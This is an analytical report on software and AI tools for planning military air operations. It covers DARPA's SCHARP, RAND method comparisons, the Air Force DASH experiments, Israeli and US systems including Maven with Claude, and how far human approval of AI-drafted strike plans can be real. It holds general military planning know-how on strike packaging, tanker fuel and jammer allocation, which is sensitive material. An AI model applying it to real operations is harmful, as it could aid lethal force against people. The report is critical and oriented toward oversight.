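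### A planner that writes the whole order

DARPA's Resilient Synchronized Planning and Assessment for the Contested Environment program (RSPACE) was much more ambitious. It was meant mainly to let planning continue if an attack or a communications failure cut off an air operations center. In AFCEA's *DARPA Offers Advanced Planning System to the Air Force*, program manager Craig Lawrence described the center as one place with up to a couple of thousand people managing an air battle. DARPA wanted staff at several sites to be able to plan parts of the same order.

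The program also funded automation. Lawrence said planners never ended up liking tools that only let them "press the easy button", so the developers tried to automate as much as possible while still letting planners direct the process and understand the result.

One of the program's planners was SCHARP, from the Kestrel Institute in California. It reads a ranked target list, the aircraft and bombs at each base, and limits such as airspace restrictions, and it produces an air tasking order. Becker, Fitzpatrick and Smith, in *SCHARP Scenario Planning Algorithms*, describe it as a hierarchy of small programs. A plan manager hands out tasks. Under it are managers for strikes, refueling, air defense suppression and other kinds of mission, and each of these requests proposals, called bids, from programs that represent the flying units. For a strike, the process goes roughly like this:

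1. The plan manager takes the next target, or cluster of targets, in order of priority and sends it to the strike manager.
2. The strike manager requests a candidate mission from every strike unit. Each unit's program looks for free sorties, calculates a route, chooses bombs and estimates fuel. If it cannot find a workable mission, it returns an empty bid.
3. The strike manager builds a trial package around each candidate. If the route passes a missile site or an enemy airfield, it requests jammers or fighter escorts, which join the strike aircraft at the edge of enemy airspace and follow the same route.
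4. It requests fuel from tankers that are already in the plan.
5. If one mission cannot hit every aim point, it adds more missions.
6. It keeps the best package by a measure that the user has chosen, such as the shortest flight or the most damage, and reserves the aircraft.
7. The plan manager goes on to the next target.

For missions that wait in an orbit, such as fighter patrols, the orbit manager normally takes the first workable bid without comparing the rest.

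The reservations would have prevented some of the errors described earlier. SCHARP subtracts sorties from a unit's supply as it assigns them, so it could not have given the same jammer sorties to two distant strike packages, as the planners did on January 21, 1991. It also keeps a running total of each tanker's fuel. If three flights have already reserved most of OLIVE 60's fuel, a fourth flight's request fails and the program has to look for another tanker.

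SCHARP schedules tankers first, based on an estimate of how much fuel the whole plan will need. The tanker units do not add missions when a strike later requests fuel, so if the estimate is too low, a strike could fail for lack of fuel while a tanker sits unused at its base.

### What SCHARP does when something is missing

A reviewer needs to know when the program gives up and when it carries on. These are its rules for strikes:

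| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| No tanker can supply the fuel | The package fails |
| No jammers or escorts are available | The package fails, unless the user has allowed packages to fly without them |
| The units cannot hit every target in the task | The whole package fails, including the part they could have hit |
| The package needs extra strike missions | SCHARP adds them but assumes that the first mission's jammers and escorts are enough |

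The first three rules leave a record because the plan manager marks the task as failed. This is an improvement on the third day of the Gulf War, when missing strikes left no trace in the order. With SCHARP, a reviewer can start from the list of failures.

The last rule is more dangerous because the package counts as a success. Suppose SCHARP plans four F-16s with two jammers, then finds that the target has too many aim points and adds 12 more F-16s but no jammers. Two jammers may still be enough, since all the aircraft fly together, but the program does not check. A reviewer could find these cases quickly by listing every package with more than one strike mission.

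Becker and colleagues don't describe SCHARP comparing routes between packages, so a staff would still need to check for airspace conflicts separately. SCHARP also takes the target list as given, so it would have planned an efficient attack on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, with the correct number of bombs and enough fuel for the return flight.

### Following the commander's guidance

SCHARP lets a commander set the percentage of the air effort for each kind of mission. The program adds up all the sorties the units can fly that day and multiplies the total by each percentage. It then goes through the units to fill each role, starting with strikes. It first takes units that have strikes as their preferred role, then those that have it as their second choice, and so on. It then does the same for close air support and the remaining roles.

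In this invented example, five units can fly 100 sorties, and the commander wants 30 percent for strikes, 20 percent for close air support, 20 percent for air defense suppression, and 15 percent each for offensive and defensive fighter missions.

| Unit | Sorties | First choice of role | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Strike | Air defense suppression |
| B | 30 | Strike | Close air support |
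| C | 20 | Close air support | Strike |
| D | 15 | Offensive fighter missions | Defensive fighter missions |
| E | 15 | Defensive fighter missions | Offensive fighter missions |

A perfect answer exists. Unit A can do all the suppression, B all the strikes and C all the close air support, while D and E take their first choices. Whether the program finds this answer depends on which unit comes first in its list:

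| Role | Requested | Result with A listed first | Result with B listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 30 | 30 (20 from A, 10 from B) | 30 (all from B) |
| Close air support | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Air defense suppression | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Offensive fighter missions | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Defensive fighter missions | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Unused | 0 | 20 | 0 |

When A is listed first, the program assigns A's sorties to strikes before it assigns any to suppression. No other unit can suppress air defenses, so the commander who requested 20 suppression sorties gets none, and 20 of B's sorties are left unassigned. This assumes the program can divide a unit's sorties between roles. If it cannot, strikes get 50 sorties and suppression still gets none.

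The reviewer would first notice that every strike needing air defense suppression had failed, and might infer from the list of failed targets that there were too few aircraft. Someone who compared the requested percentages with the actual ones would find the cause in under a minute, and could fix it by making suppression the first choice for unit A.

After generating a plan, SCHARP calculates summary figures that its developers call "baseball cards". A commander can try different percentages, or attack northern targets in the morning instead of the afternoon, and compare the results. This helps with a commander's broad decisions, but each alternative adds more details to check. If one large order takes a person about six hours to read, five alternatives would take 30 hours. In practice, a staff would compare the plans by their summary figures and read only the one they chose.

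Replanning creates a similar problem. Because SCHARP handles targets in order of priority, adding a target near the top of the list can divert aircraft from a lower target, which is then assigned aircraft meant for another. One late change could alter dozens of unrelated missions. The reviewer would need a list of every change from the last version and might still have to recheck much of the plan.

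When several sites make a plan together, someone also needs to look at the whole plan. One site publishes the final order, but the staff planning tankers and the staff planning strikes may be thousands of miles apart. Lawrence told AFCEA that the Air Force would have to work out "who is responsible for what".

### How much a simple rule costs

SCHARP takes targets in order of priority, which resembles a method that RAND tested for the Air Force. The second volume of RAND's study, *Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, compares this "greedy" rule with an optimizer, a program that searches for the combination of missions with the greatest total value. For example, four aircraft might be available for three possible missions. One mission is worth 10 and needs all four aircraft. The others are worth 7 and 6 and need two each. The greedy rule picks the first mission and scores 10, while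 the optimizer picks the other two and scores 13.

RAND's test problem had 20 aircraft, four tankers, eight bases and 50 possible missions in a 24-hour period. The researchers first made 100 smaller problems by drawing ten missions at random. The optimizer found the best plan every time, and the greedy rule did so in 46 percent of cases. They then ran both methods on the full problem:

| | Greedy rule | Optimizer |
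|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 2 seconds | 10 hours |
| Shortfall from the best possible value | Within 17% | Within 2% |
| Missions scheduled | 31 | 32 |
| Missions refueled per tanker flight | 2.6 | 7.5 |

The optimizer overtook the greedy rule after about ten minutes, so most of the ten-hour run produced only small improvements. But the test problem was small and relied on generous assumptions, such as instant refueling. A real order has many more missions, and the optimizer could take far longer than a staff can wait.

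The greedy plan is also easier for a person to check. If it leaves out an important mission, it is always because the aircraft or tankers that mission needed had gone to missions higher on the list, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading down the list. The optimizer sometimes skips an important mission to fit in several lesser ones, and a reviewer who notices the omission cannot easily tell whether it is a worthwhile trade or the result of a mistake in the values entered.

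The optimizer's efficient use of tankers also makes its plan easier to disrupt. If 7.5 missions depend on each tanker flight, one broken tanker disrupts nearly three times as many missions as under the greedy plan. The planners in Riyadh had to loosen a similarly tight schedule in 1991. An optimizer will keep some tankers in reserve only if someone specifies that requirement.

### Which methods suited which tasks

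RAND also tried to rate methods without building each one. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, scored ten command tasks for difficulties such as time pressure and scarce data, and ten AI methods for abilities such as speed and explainability. A panel of AI experts judged which abilities were essential for which difficulties. The researchers then multiplied the matching scores and added them up. For the master air attack plan, the result was:

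| Ability | Greedy rule | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of computation | 24 | 0 |
| Finding the best plan | 3 | 12 |
| Explainability | 32 | 24 |
| Five other abilities, with equal scores | 140 | 140 |
| Total | 199 | 176 |

The greedy rule won mainly because it was fast. Its advantage in explainability was worth only eight points, slightly less than it lost for producing worse plans. RAND also considered a hybrid, in which the greedy rule produces a quick plan and the optimizer improves it for as long as time allows. The hybrid scored 200, and a one-point difference is meaningless on a scale built from rough judgments. The hybrid is still sensible, because the staff would always have a usable plan.

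Methods that learn from experience did badly on the abilities that matter for review. Walsh and colleagues gave the four learning methods an average of 0 out of 4 for assuredness, an expert's ability to confirm that a system works as intended. The six others averaged 3.3. The learning methods also had little to learn from, since few records or simulations of real air planning existed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues warned in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a separate RAND study of mission planning, that the choice of rewards for a learning program can drastically change its behavior, often in unexpected ways.

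A broader RAND report, by Lingel, Hagen and colleagues (2020), in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, suggested different kinds of AI for different jobs:

| Job | Suggested method |
|---|---|
| Combine intelligence from several sources | Computer vision |
| Extract information from speech and text, and watch staff chat for conflicts | Language processing |
| Recommend ways to achieve an objective | Expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists |
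| Match aircraft and other forces to targets and schedule them | Automated planners |
| Tasks for which nobody knows the best tactics | Machine learning |

Lingel and colleagues found that a chat program and ordinary office software were the two most widely installed products in air operations centers. Neither was connected to the centers' other programs. A planner could agree in chat to move a tanker, but no conflict check would include the move until someone typed it into the planning system.

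### Watching the plan after takeoff

The first part of RSPACE to reach the Air Force was a monitoring tool, the Distributed, Interactive, Command-and-Control Tool (DIRECT). BAE Systems, a defense company, developed it for duty officers, who manage an order while crews are flying it. DIRECT projects each aircraft's expected position and remaining fuel and weapons, compares these projections with incoming reports, and alerts the officer to deviations. The program was also meant to identify cascading effects on later missions.

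A tool like this could help with the chain of delays described at the start, in which a late tanker could leave a second package without its jammers. An officer who learned at 0225Z that OLIVE 60 was late would have more than an hour before that package needed the jammers. But DIRECT compares events with the plan, so it would raise no alarm if the plan assigned PINTO 21 to the wrong bridge and the flight arrived there on time.

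Monitoring also covers some of what a review before publication misses. Lingel and colleagues report that 79 percent of aim points in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were for targets planned outside the normal tasking cycle, so even a careful reading of the published order would have missed most of them.

BAE Systems (2021) announced that DIRECT was moving into Air Force use after less than five years and at a cost of about $13 million. The company called it the Air Force's future "key mission planning system", which seems overstated because the functions described are mostly monitoring and assessment. It reported several live demonstrations with operational units but no figures for missed problems or false alarms. False alarms matter because in 2003 TBMCS produced more conflict alerts than the staff could resolve. The announcement does not mention SCHARP or any other program that writes orders.

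### Kessel Run and the replacement of TBMCS

The Air Force got DIRECT through Kessel Run, its own software organization. Kessel Run grew out of an earlier modernization program's failure, which Lingel and colleagues attribute to security weaknesses and trouble integrating other companies' software. Its developers release small improvements often and revise them after hearing from users.

Its main product for air operations centers is the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS), which combines programs for planning refueling, choosing targets, and scheduling fighters and bombers in what looks like a single website. It shows tankers together with the strikes that need them, a view the production staff of 1991 did not have.

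The center at Al Udeid in Qatar, which runs air operations in the Middle East, first used KRADOS for a real attack plan in May 2021. Volpe (2021), an Air Force public affairs officer, wrote that KRADOS would phase out TBMCS and was the future system for all the service's centers. The center replaced TBMCS on November 20, 2022. Kessel Run's *AFCENT’s 609th CAOC shifts to user-focused software suite* describes this as the first time the center had built and flown its orders without TBMCS or the attack plan toolkit, the program that had hosted the Intelligent Pairing Assistant.

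The other centers have moved more slowly. The Air Force's manual of June 2024 still relied on TBMCS. In February 2026, the air operations center system in the field was still the older Increment 10.1, and KRADOS had started rolling out, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for 'Next-Gen' Air Operations Center*. KRADOS has replaced TBMCS in Qatar, but there is no good evidence that it had done so across the Air Force's 21 centers by early 2026. Kessel Run has begun planning a next-generation system that would use more AI, with a contract due in June 2027.

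It is less clear how much KRADOS decides. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFCENT Can Now Generate Air Tasking Orders in the Cloud* reported in 2021 that KRADOS automated work that usually took dozens of people using separate systems. Much of that work could have been copying information between programs, which software can do without choosing any aircraft. As with the attack plan toolkit, less retyping means fewer people read the entries, so a center that frees dozens of staff may want to assign a few of them to check the entries.

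### An experiment on planning with automated help

Researchers at MIT built StrikeView, a program for assigning Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. Users could match missiles to missions one at a time or have the program propose a full set of matches. In the laboratory study *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested whether people used the automation more when they were short of time.

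Eighteen people, mostly MIT students, took part, but software faults spoiled the data from two of them, leaving 16 to analyze. Each participant did two five-minute tasks. One ran normally. In the other, new orders reversed the missions' order of importance after three and a half minutes, leaving participants 90 seconds to revise their plans.

The time pressure roughly doubled the odds of using the automation. If 40 percent of people would normally use the function, doubling the odds raises the figure to 57 percent. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller or larger (the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio was 1.16 to 3.42). The quality of the plans did not differ significantly between the two tasks. The automation may have made up for the lost time, or the pressure may have been too mild to do any harm.

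People varied a lot in their willingness to use the automation. Some refused because the researchers had told them that its plans were not the best possible, and they thought they could do better by hand. The sudden change of priorities seemed to hurt these people most. An experienced Air Force officer considered the automated plan good enough and used it. The participant who scored best under time pressure also trusted the automation, then changed the assignment of two missiles.

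That participant's approach is a good model for working with a planner like SCHARP, but it depends on knowing which two assignments to change. Boussemart and colleagues observed that people who relied on the automation usually knew the data less well and made only limited improvements. This is weak evidence because it comes from watching a few participants, but it is plausible, since matching 30 missiles by hand requires looking at each one.

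The experiment did not test whether people catch a machine's mistakes. StrikeView's proposals could be poor, but they never broke a firm rule, such as the type of warhead a mission required. A participant who accepted every match without reading it could not have approved a forbidden one. The study therefore provides no error rate to apply to an air tasking order.

### From five minutes to a day's order

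The finding most likely to hold in a real headquarters is that people turn to automation when time is short. Air planners face the same kind of late change. An hour before publication, they would be very tempted to use a program that can rewrite the plan in seconds, but they would also have the least time to read the new version.

Other results are harder to apply to real planning. Navy and Air Force planners are trained officers who work in teams for many hours, while the participants had a short practice session and worked alone. The participants' missiles did not need tankers, escorts or jammers, so one bad match could not disrupt the rest of the plan the way a late tanker can. Real errors may also be rare, and someone who has read 400 correct missions in a row is probably less alert than a student five minutes into a contest for a $60 prize.

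A more useful experiment would plant errors in a realistic order. Researchers could have SCHARP write an order of 725 missions, then introduce 20 faults of different kinds, such as a bridge that has already fallen or a large package with too few jammers. Officers would check it in the time they normally have, some with the program's explanations and some without. Planting many faults would make the estimated miss rate more precise. If 16 officers each looked for a single fault and four missed it, the miss rate would be 25 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 52 percent. With 20 faults each, there would be 320 chances to miss one, and the same miss rate would narrow the range to about 20 to 30 percent if the misses were independent. Some officers are more careful than others, so the misses would not be entirely independent, and the researchers would want more officers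 as well as more faults.

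## AI-generated air plans and human approval, 2023 to 2026

The participants in the MIT study of missile planning were mostly students. In April 2025, the US Air Force began testing AI planning tools with its own crews, in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Israel and the United States also used planning and targeting software in air campaigns against Iran. Officials in both countries said people still made the final decisions, while critics doubted people could check so much so quickly.

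### How the DASH experiments worked

The first two-week round took place in Las Vegas, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Their work is closer to changing a published air tasking order than to writing one. The Air Force's model of command lists 52 decisions, and each early round covered only one of them, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

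In the second round, in July 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and a team of military programmers watched crews work without help and then wrote tools for them. Each tool read an incoming task and produced a ranked list of options, often with reasons. In the third round, in September, American, Canadian and British crews had to write whole courses of action, which also covered routes, timing and supporting aircraft. MASH, a larger event in May 2026, linked three tools from different companies.

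| Round | People alone | With AI tools | Quality of the tools' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | No figure | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans usable | Under a minute | 97% of plans usable for the best tool |
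| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | No figure |

### Subtle faults and too many options

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the program, gave the times for the second round in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) and added that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The faults were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. An official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Both statements can be true, because people also make mistakes. But at the same error rate, ten options contain, on average, more than three times as many bad ones as three.

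One tool's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. At least two thirds of its invalid recommendations therefore had the same cause. A reviewer who spots the pattern can find the other cases with the same search, but one who doesn't know about the underlying problem could miss all of them.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 per problem. One person would need 50 hours to read one tool's output at 30 seconds per option. In practice, an officer looks at the top of the list, so the ranking determines which options the officer considers.

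The tools also suggested weapons and sensors that the crews did not know well. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would normally think of a reconnaissance plane, when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. A tool can help someone like him most by suggesting something unfamiliar, but he would then struggle to notice if the suggestion was wrong.

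### What the 97 percent figure measures

Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in the third round, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people wrote. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

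The organizers had deliberately given the crews problems outside their normal training. Besides planning airstrikes, the crews had to investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled Navy ship. They had an hour to work from about 20 pages of briefing material and unclassified data that differed from what they used at work, and people forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure. The 48 percent therefore probably understates what the same crews could do with familiar problems. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand, so the 97 percent reflects a good deal of human work as well as the tool.

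The figure also compares the best of several tools with people's typical performance. Henley gives neither the other tools' scores nor the number of plans. If 32 of 33 plans were usable, for example, the tool's true rate could plausibly be between 85 and 99 percent.

The simulation could not fully include weather, so organizers manually announced effects such as airfield closures. The third round was therefore a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of fault General Claude described, in which a sensor did not suit the weather.

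Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action was one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. The results are still good evidence that software can quickly draft plausible plans for new problems, but much weaker evidence about human review, because these accounts don't show how often officers accepted faulty plans. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. An officer who expects to finish a draft probably reads it more closely than one who expects only to approve it.

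### Linking the tools together

MASH linked three tools that, in turn, identified what was in the area, matched forces to it, and wrote courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that a week earlier his team had needed up to an hour for one task, and that it could now do five or six in that time. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra week of practice.

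Linking tools lets errors build up. If each of three tools is right 97 percent of the time and their errors are independent, about 91 percent of the results will be error-free. With 13 steps, the figure falls to 67 percent. An early mistake is also hard to see later. If the first tool labels a fishing boat as a missile boat, the second can choose a suitable weapon for a missile boat, and the third can write a sound plan for using it. An officer who looks only at the finished plan would find it consistent.

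*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Air Force released an account of its latest round in September 2026. That account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), describes changes to the rules of engagement during the scenario but does not include the share of plans that were usable. Ohlund said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems are more realistic, but they will make a figure like 97 percent harder to calculate, since experts may disagree about which plans are valid.

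### Fire Factory and Loham in Israel

Israel's military was using AI to organize air raids by July 2023, when Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) described two separate systems. One recommended targets. The other, Fire Factory, calculated bomb loads for thousands of targets that the military had already approved, assigned the targets to aircraft and drones, and proposed a schedule. SCHARP did roughly the same job for DARPA. Because Fire Factory started from approved targets, it would not reveal that one of them was wrong.

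According to The Japan Times (2023), an Israeli official said that people vetted and approved both the individual targets and the raid plans. A colonel quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Israel AI facilitates military operations* said that work that once took hours now took minutes, with "a few more minutes for human review". One person with five minutes to review a plan covering 1,000 targets would have 0.3 seconds per target. The colonel did not give the size of a plan or the number of reviewers, so the real figure could be very different. The military would not discuss specific operations, and the reports include no error rates or outside tests.

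There is better evidence of planning software in Israel's campaigns against Iran in June 2025 and in 2026, but it comes from Colonel Rotem Bashi, who is responsible for the software as commander of Matzpen, the military's software unit. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, he called Loham the core system the air force relied on to plan strikes. Loham links the list of targets with aircraft, bombs and fuel so that commanders can plan waves of attacks by hundreds of aircraft. It first became operational during the 2025 campaign. Neither this interview nor one in The Jerusalem Post connects Loham with Fire Factory.

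The Jerusalem Post reported that Loham "handled all the planning" for the attacks on Iran. Bashi himself claimed less, saying that his unit's software "helped decide priorities" and helped integrate whole waves of attacks. He also said that approval came after detailed planning and before the attack. Loham was clearly important to scheduling the strikes, but the interviews do not establish how many assignments it proposed and how many were entered by planners.

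Two other Israeli programs do some of the checking. Gantt-IT manages timelines for all the services and provides data to prevent airstrikes on targets where ground troops are present and simultaneous attacks by two units on the same target. Staff used to arrange this by telephone. Another program, Pkuda, helps officers draft orders, compares them with past orders and highlights points they might have missed. A comparison like this is good at finding unusual entries but less useful when the staff have made the same mistake before, because the new order will look normal.

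### Thunderforge and the larger plans

Thunderforge is a Pentagon project for planning whole campaigns. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, chose Scale AI to lead it. The American military headquarters for the Pacific and Europe were to use it first. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025), the software would use large language models to help draft plans and would run AI wargames of different courses of action, "always under human oversight".

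Defense One (2025) reported that Thunderforge's stated scope was campaign development, allocating resources across a theater, and strategic assessment. Those decisions are above the level of an air tasking order. A Thunderforge plan might set how much of the air effort should go to attacking ports, but the stated scope does not include assigning tankers to flights.

The Pacific headquarters planned to use the tools in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). The main published result is a claim about speed alone, made in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the company's e-book. The wargames could help find weak plans, but if the same model both drafts a plan and plays the enemy, it may miss the same countermove in both roles.

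### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the military used the Maven Smart System to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). Palantir builds Maven, which combines intelligence from many sources and displays it to planners. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, also used Anthropic's language model, Claude, through Maven.

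Officials connected Maven mainly with targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out how a target reaches an order:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools.
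3. Specialists match targets with weapons.
4. A lawyer advises on the consequences of different strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff use the plan to write air tasking orders.

Maven finds targets, matches weapons to them and assesses damage, so it mostly helps with the second and third steps. According to Defense One, Claude was an add-on that made Maven easier to use and helped its parts work together, but it did not recommend targets directly. Stanley's statement is good evidence that Maven supported the strikes, but it doesn't show that Maven or Claude assigned tankers, jammers or times over target.

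The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* goes further, quoting a report that Maven and Claude were "turning weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". That could include scheduling, but the phrase is too general to confirm this.

*Beyond Targeting*, a July 2026 study of the air tasking cycle, also suggests that scheduling remained largely separate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed an AI system that would support the whole cycle and shorten its planning time of about 72 hours. They wrote that the system did not exist yet, although parts of it might be in development, and that classification limited what they knew. The main obstacle was data, much of which units kept in their own spreadsheets and slides. This would also limit any checking program, because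 the program cannot tell whether a squadron has PINTO 21's bombs if the squadron's stocks are in a spreadsheet it cannot read.

Air operations centers have started to adopt AI in other ways. In April 2026, more than 100 people attended a training day for the center in Hawaii that plans air operations in the Pacific. Patterson reports in *Pacific Operator Training Day* that Lieutenant General Laura Lenderman told them the change would affect "how we trust new ways of operating". Patterson writes that the aim is to automate slow processes, but does not mention any used to write the air tasking order.

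### The school in Minab

On the first day of the American campaign, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 170 people, most of them students. By May, an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible, according to Klare's summary of a New York Times report that cited officials.

The preliminary findings reported by Defense One concern outdated information. The school building had once belonged to a neighboring military base, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target. The findings do not attribute the error to Maven, Claude or any scheduling program.

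Defense One argues that targeting had become too fast for people to validate, but this is the outlet's inference, and the timing gives some reason to doubt it. The fence had been there for at least nine years, and planners had probably listed the building before the fighting began, since it was a fixed target struck on the first day. If so, the reviewers may have had weeks to check it. The larger number of targets could still have reduced the attention given to each. As with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a reviewer needed a different source, such as a recent photograph showing a playground.

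### What American policy requires

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that people would always have the last word on which targets to attack and when, as DefenseScoop reported. According to Defense One, Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets.

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" as a number of minutes or reviewers. It permits weapons that select targets by themselves after a person activates them, usually once senior officials have reviewed the design. Because the directive governs weapons, it largely does not cover a program that writes a schedule for crewed aircraft.

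Cooper's promise covers only part of planning. If a general chooses the bridge and the time of the attack, a person has decided what to shoot and when, even if a program chooses PINTO 21's tanker, jammers and transponder code and nobody reviews them. An error in those entries could still leave the crew without protection when they arrive. Checks on these entries depend on the air operations center's own procedures, which in the Air Force's 2024 manual amount to a general duty of quality control.

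Rules for newer tools are unfinished. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) reported in September that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. A January 2026 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Stanley's office authority to make more military data available to AI systems.

### Whether software can make the plan reviewable

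Stanley thinks that people and machines should check each other. He told a technology conference that each makes mistakes alone, and that a person who adds context and legal judgment to fast software could "drastically reduce the errors". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly expect AI to speed up the air tasking cycle while preserving quality and human judgment. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, makes a similar claim about Maven's effect on targeting.

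Using software to check the plan is clearly right for many entries. A program can compare millions of pairs of sorties for conflicts, which no staff could do by hand. In the Air Force's MASH experiment, software called an orchestrator let tools from different companies exchange data. A center could therefore have one company's program write a plan and another's check it, which would reduce the risk that both contain the same programming error.

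The best objection is that both programs would still use the same databases, so two companies' software could both identify a school as a barracks. Software that checks orders may also leave people with the harder part of the work. Suppose 3 percent of the missions in an order of 725 are faulty, or about 22, and the software finds the 15 that break an explicit rule. The staff must then find the seven faulty missions that passed every automatic test among the remaining 710. The order is much better than before, but reviewing it is slow and seldom finds a fault.

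Software checks are worth having, but they justify approving a plan only with regard to the faults they can detect. Someone still has to compare important targets with a source outside the system.

### Whether approval at this speed is nominal

Defense One's view that targeting now outruns validation implies that a person who approves a plan at this speed approves it in name only. The strike figures seem to support this. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). One person approving them around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each. Over the whole campaign, which hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day, that person would have had just over four minutes for each.

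Staff reductions could make this worse. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If those 20 people are responsible for the same output, each answers for 100 times as much of it.

The strongest reply is that the rate of strikes doesn't measure how quickly people approve targets, since planners can approve fixed targets months ahead and several people can review different targets at once. Bashi told Ynet that preparation had allowed Israel to carry out preplanned strikes rapidly in the opening days of its 2026 campaign. Many of the 2,000 people in 2003 may also have spent their time copying information, in which case software could replace them without removing much human judgment.

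This reply works for the first day, when the plan can be months old. It is weaker for targets that appear during the fighting and for schedules that software rewrites an hour before publication.

Time alone also doesn't show whether a review is real. An experienced officer might need only a minute to reject an obviously unsuitable bomb, while ten officers with a week could approve the wrong building if they all used the same outdated map. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* emphasizes whether analysts know when to question a machine's recommendation. A useful sign would be how often reviewers reject or change the software's proposals, and why. The Israeli and American officials quoted in these accounts do not give that figure. Without it, neither the claim that approval was nominal nor the officials' assurance that it was meaningful is proven.

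### Smaller orders and mission-type orders

Another solution is to put less in the central order. A mission-type order tells a unit what to achieve and leaves it to decide how. For PINTO 21's squadron, it might read: "Make the bridge at 3518N 11642W impassable by 0600Z. Fuel is available in the eastern tanker orbit from 0200Z to 0400Z." The squadron would choose the number of aircraft, the bombs, the route and the exact time. The people choosing the bombs would then know whether the squadron has the right ones, and the central staff would have fewer entries to check.

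US Air Force doctrine has moved partway in this direction. Since 2021, it has called for centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution, and it encourages mission-type orders. The main reason is that an enemy could cut units off from their headquarters. That danger became more concrete in 2026, when Iran severely damaged the American air operations center in Qatar (Gordon, 2026, *US Air Operations Center in Qatar Was Severely Damaged by Iran*). The Marines' generic entries in 1991 were an earlier version of the idea, although the Marines used them to keep control of their own aircraft.

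The main difficulty is sharing scarce aircraft. Suppose two wings have six jammers between them. Each night, each wing is equally likely to need two or four, independently of the other. If each wing controls three, both have enough only when both need two, which happens on 25 percent of nights. If a central staff assigns all six, it can meet every request unless both wings need four, so both have enough on 75 percent of nights. Giving each wing control of its own jammers would shorten the order but leave more crews without protection.

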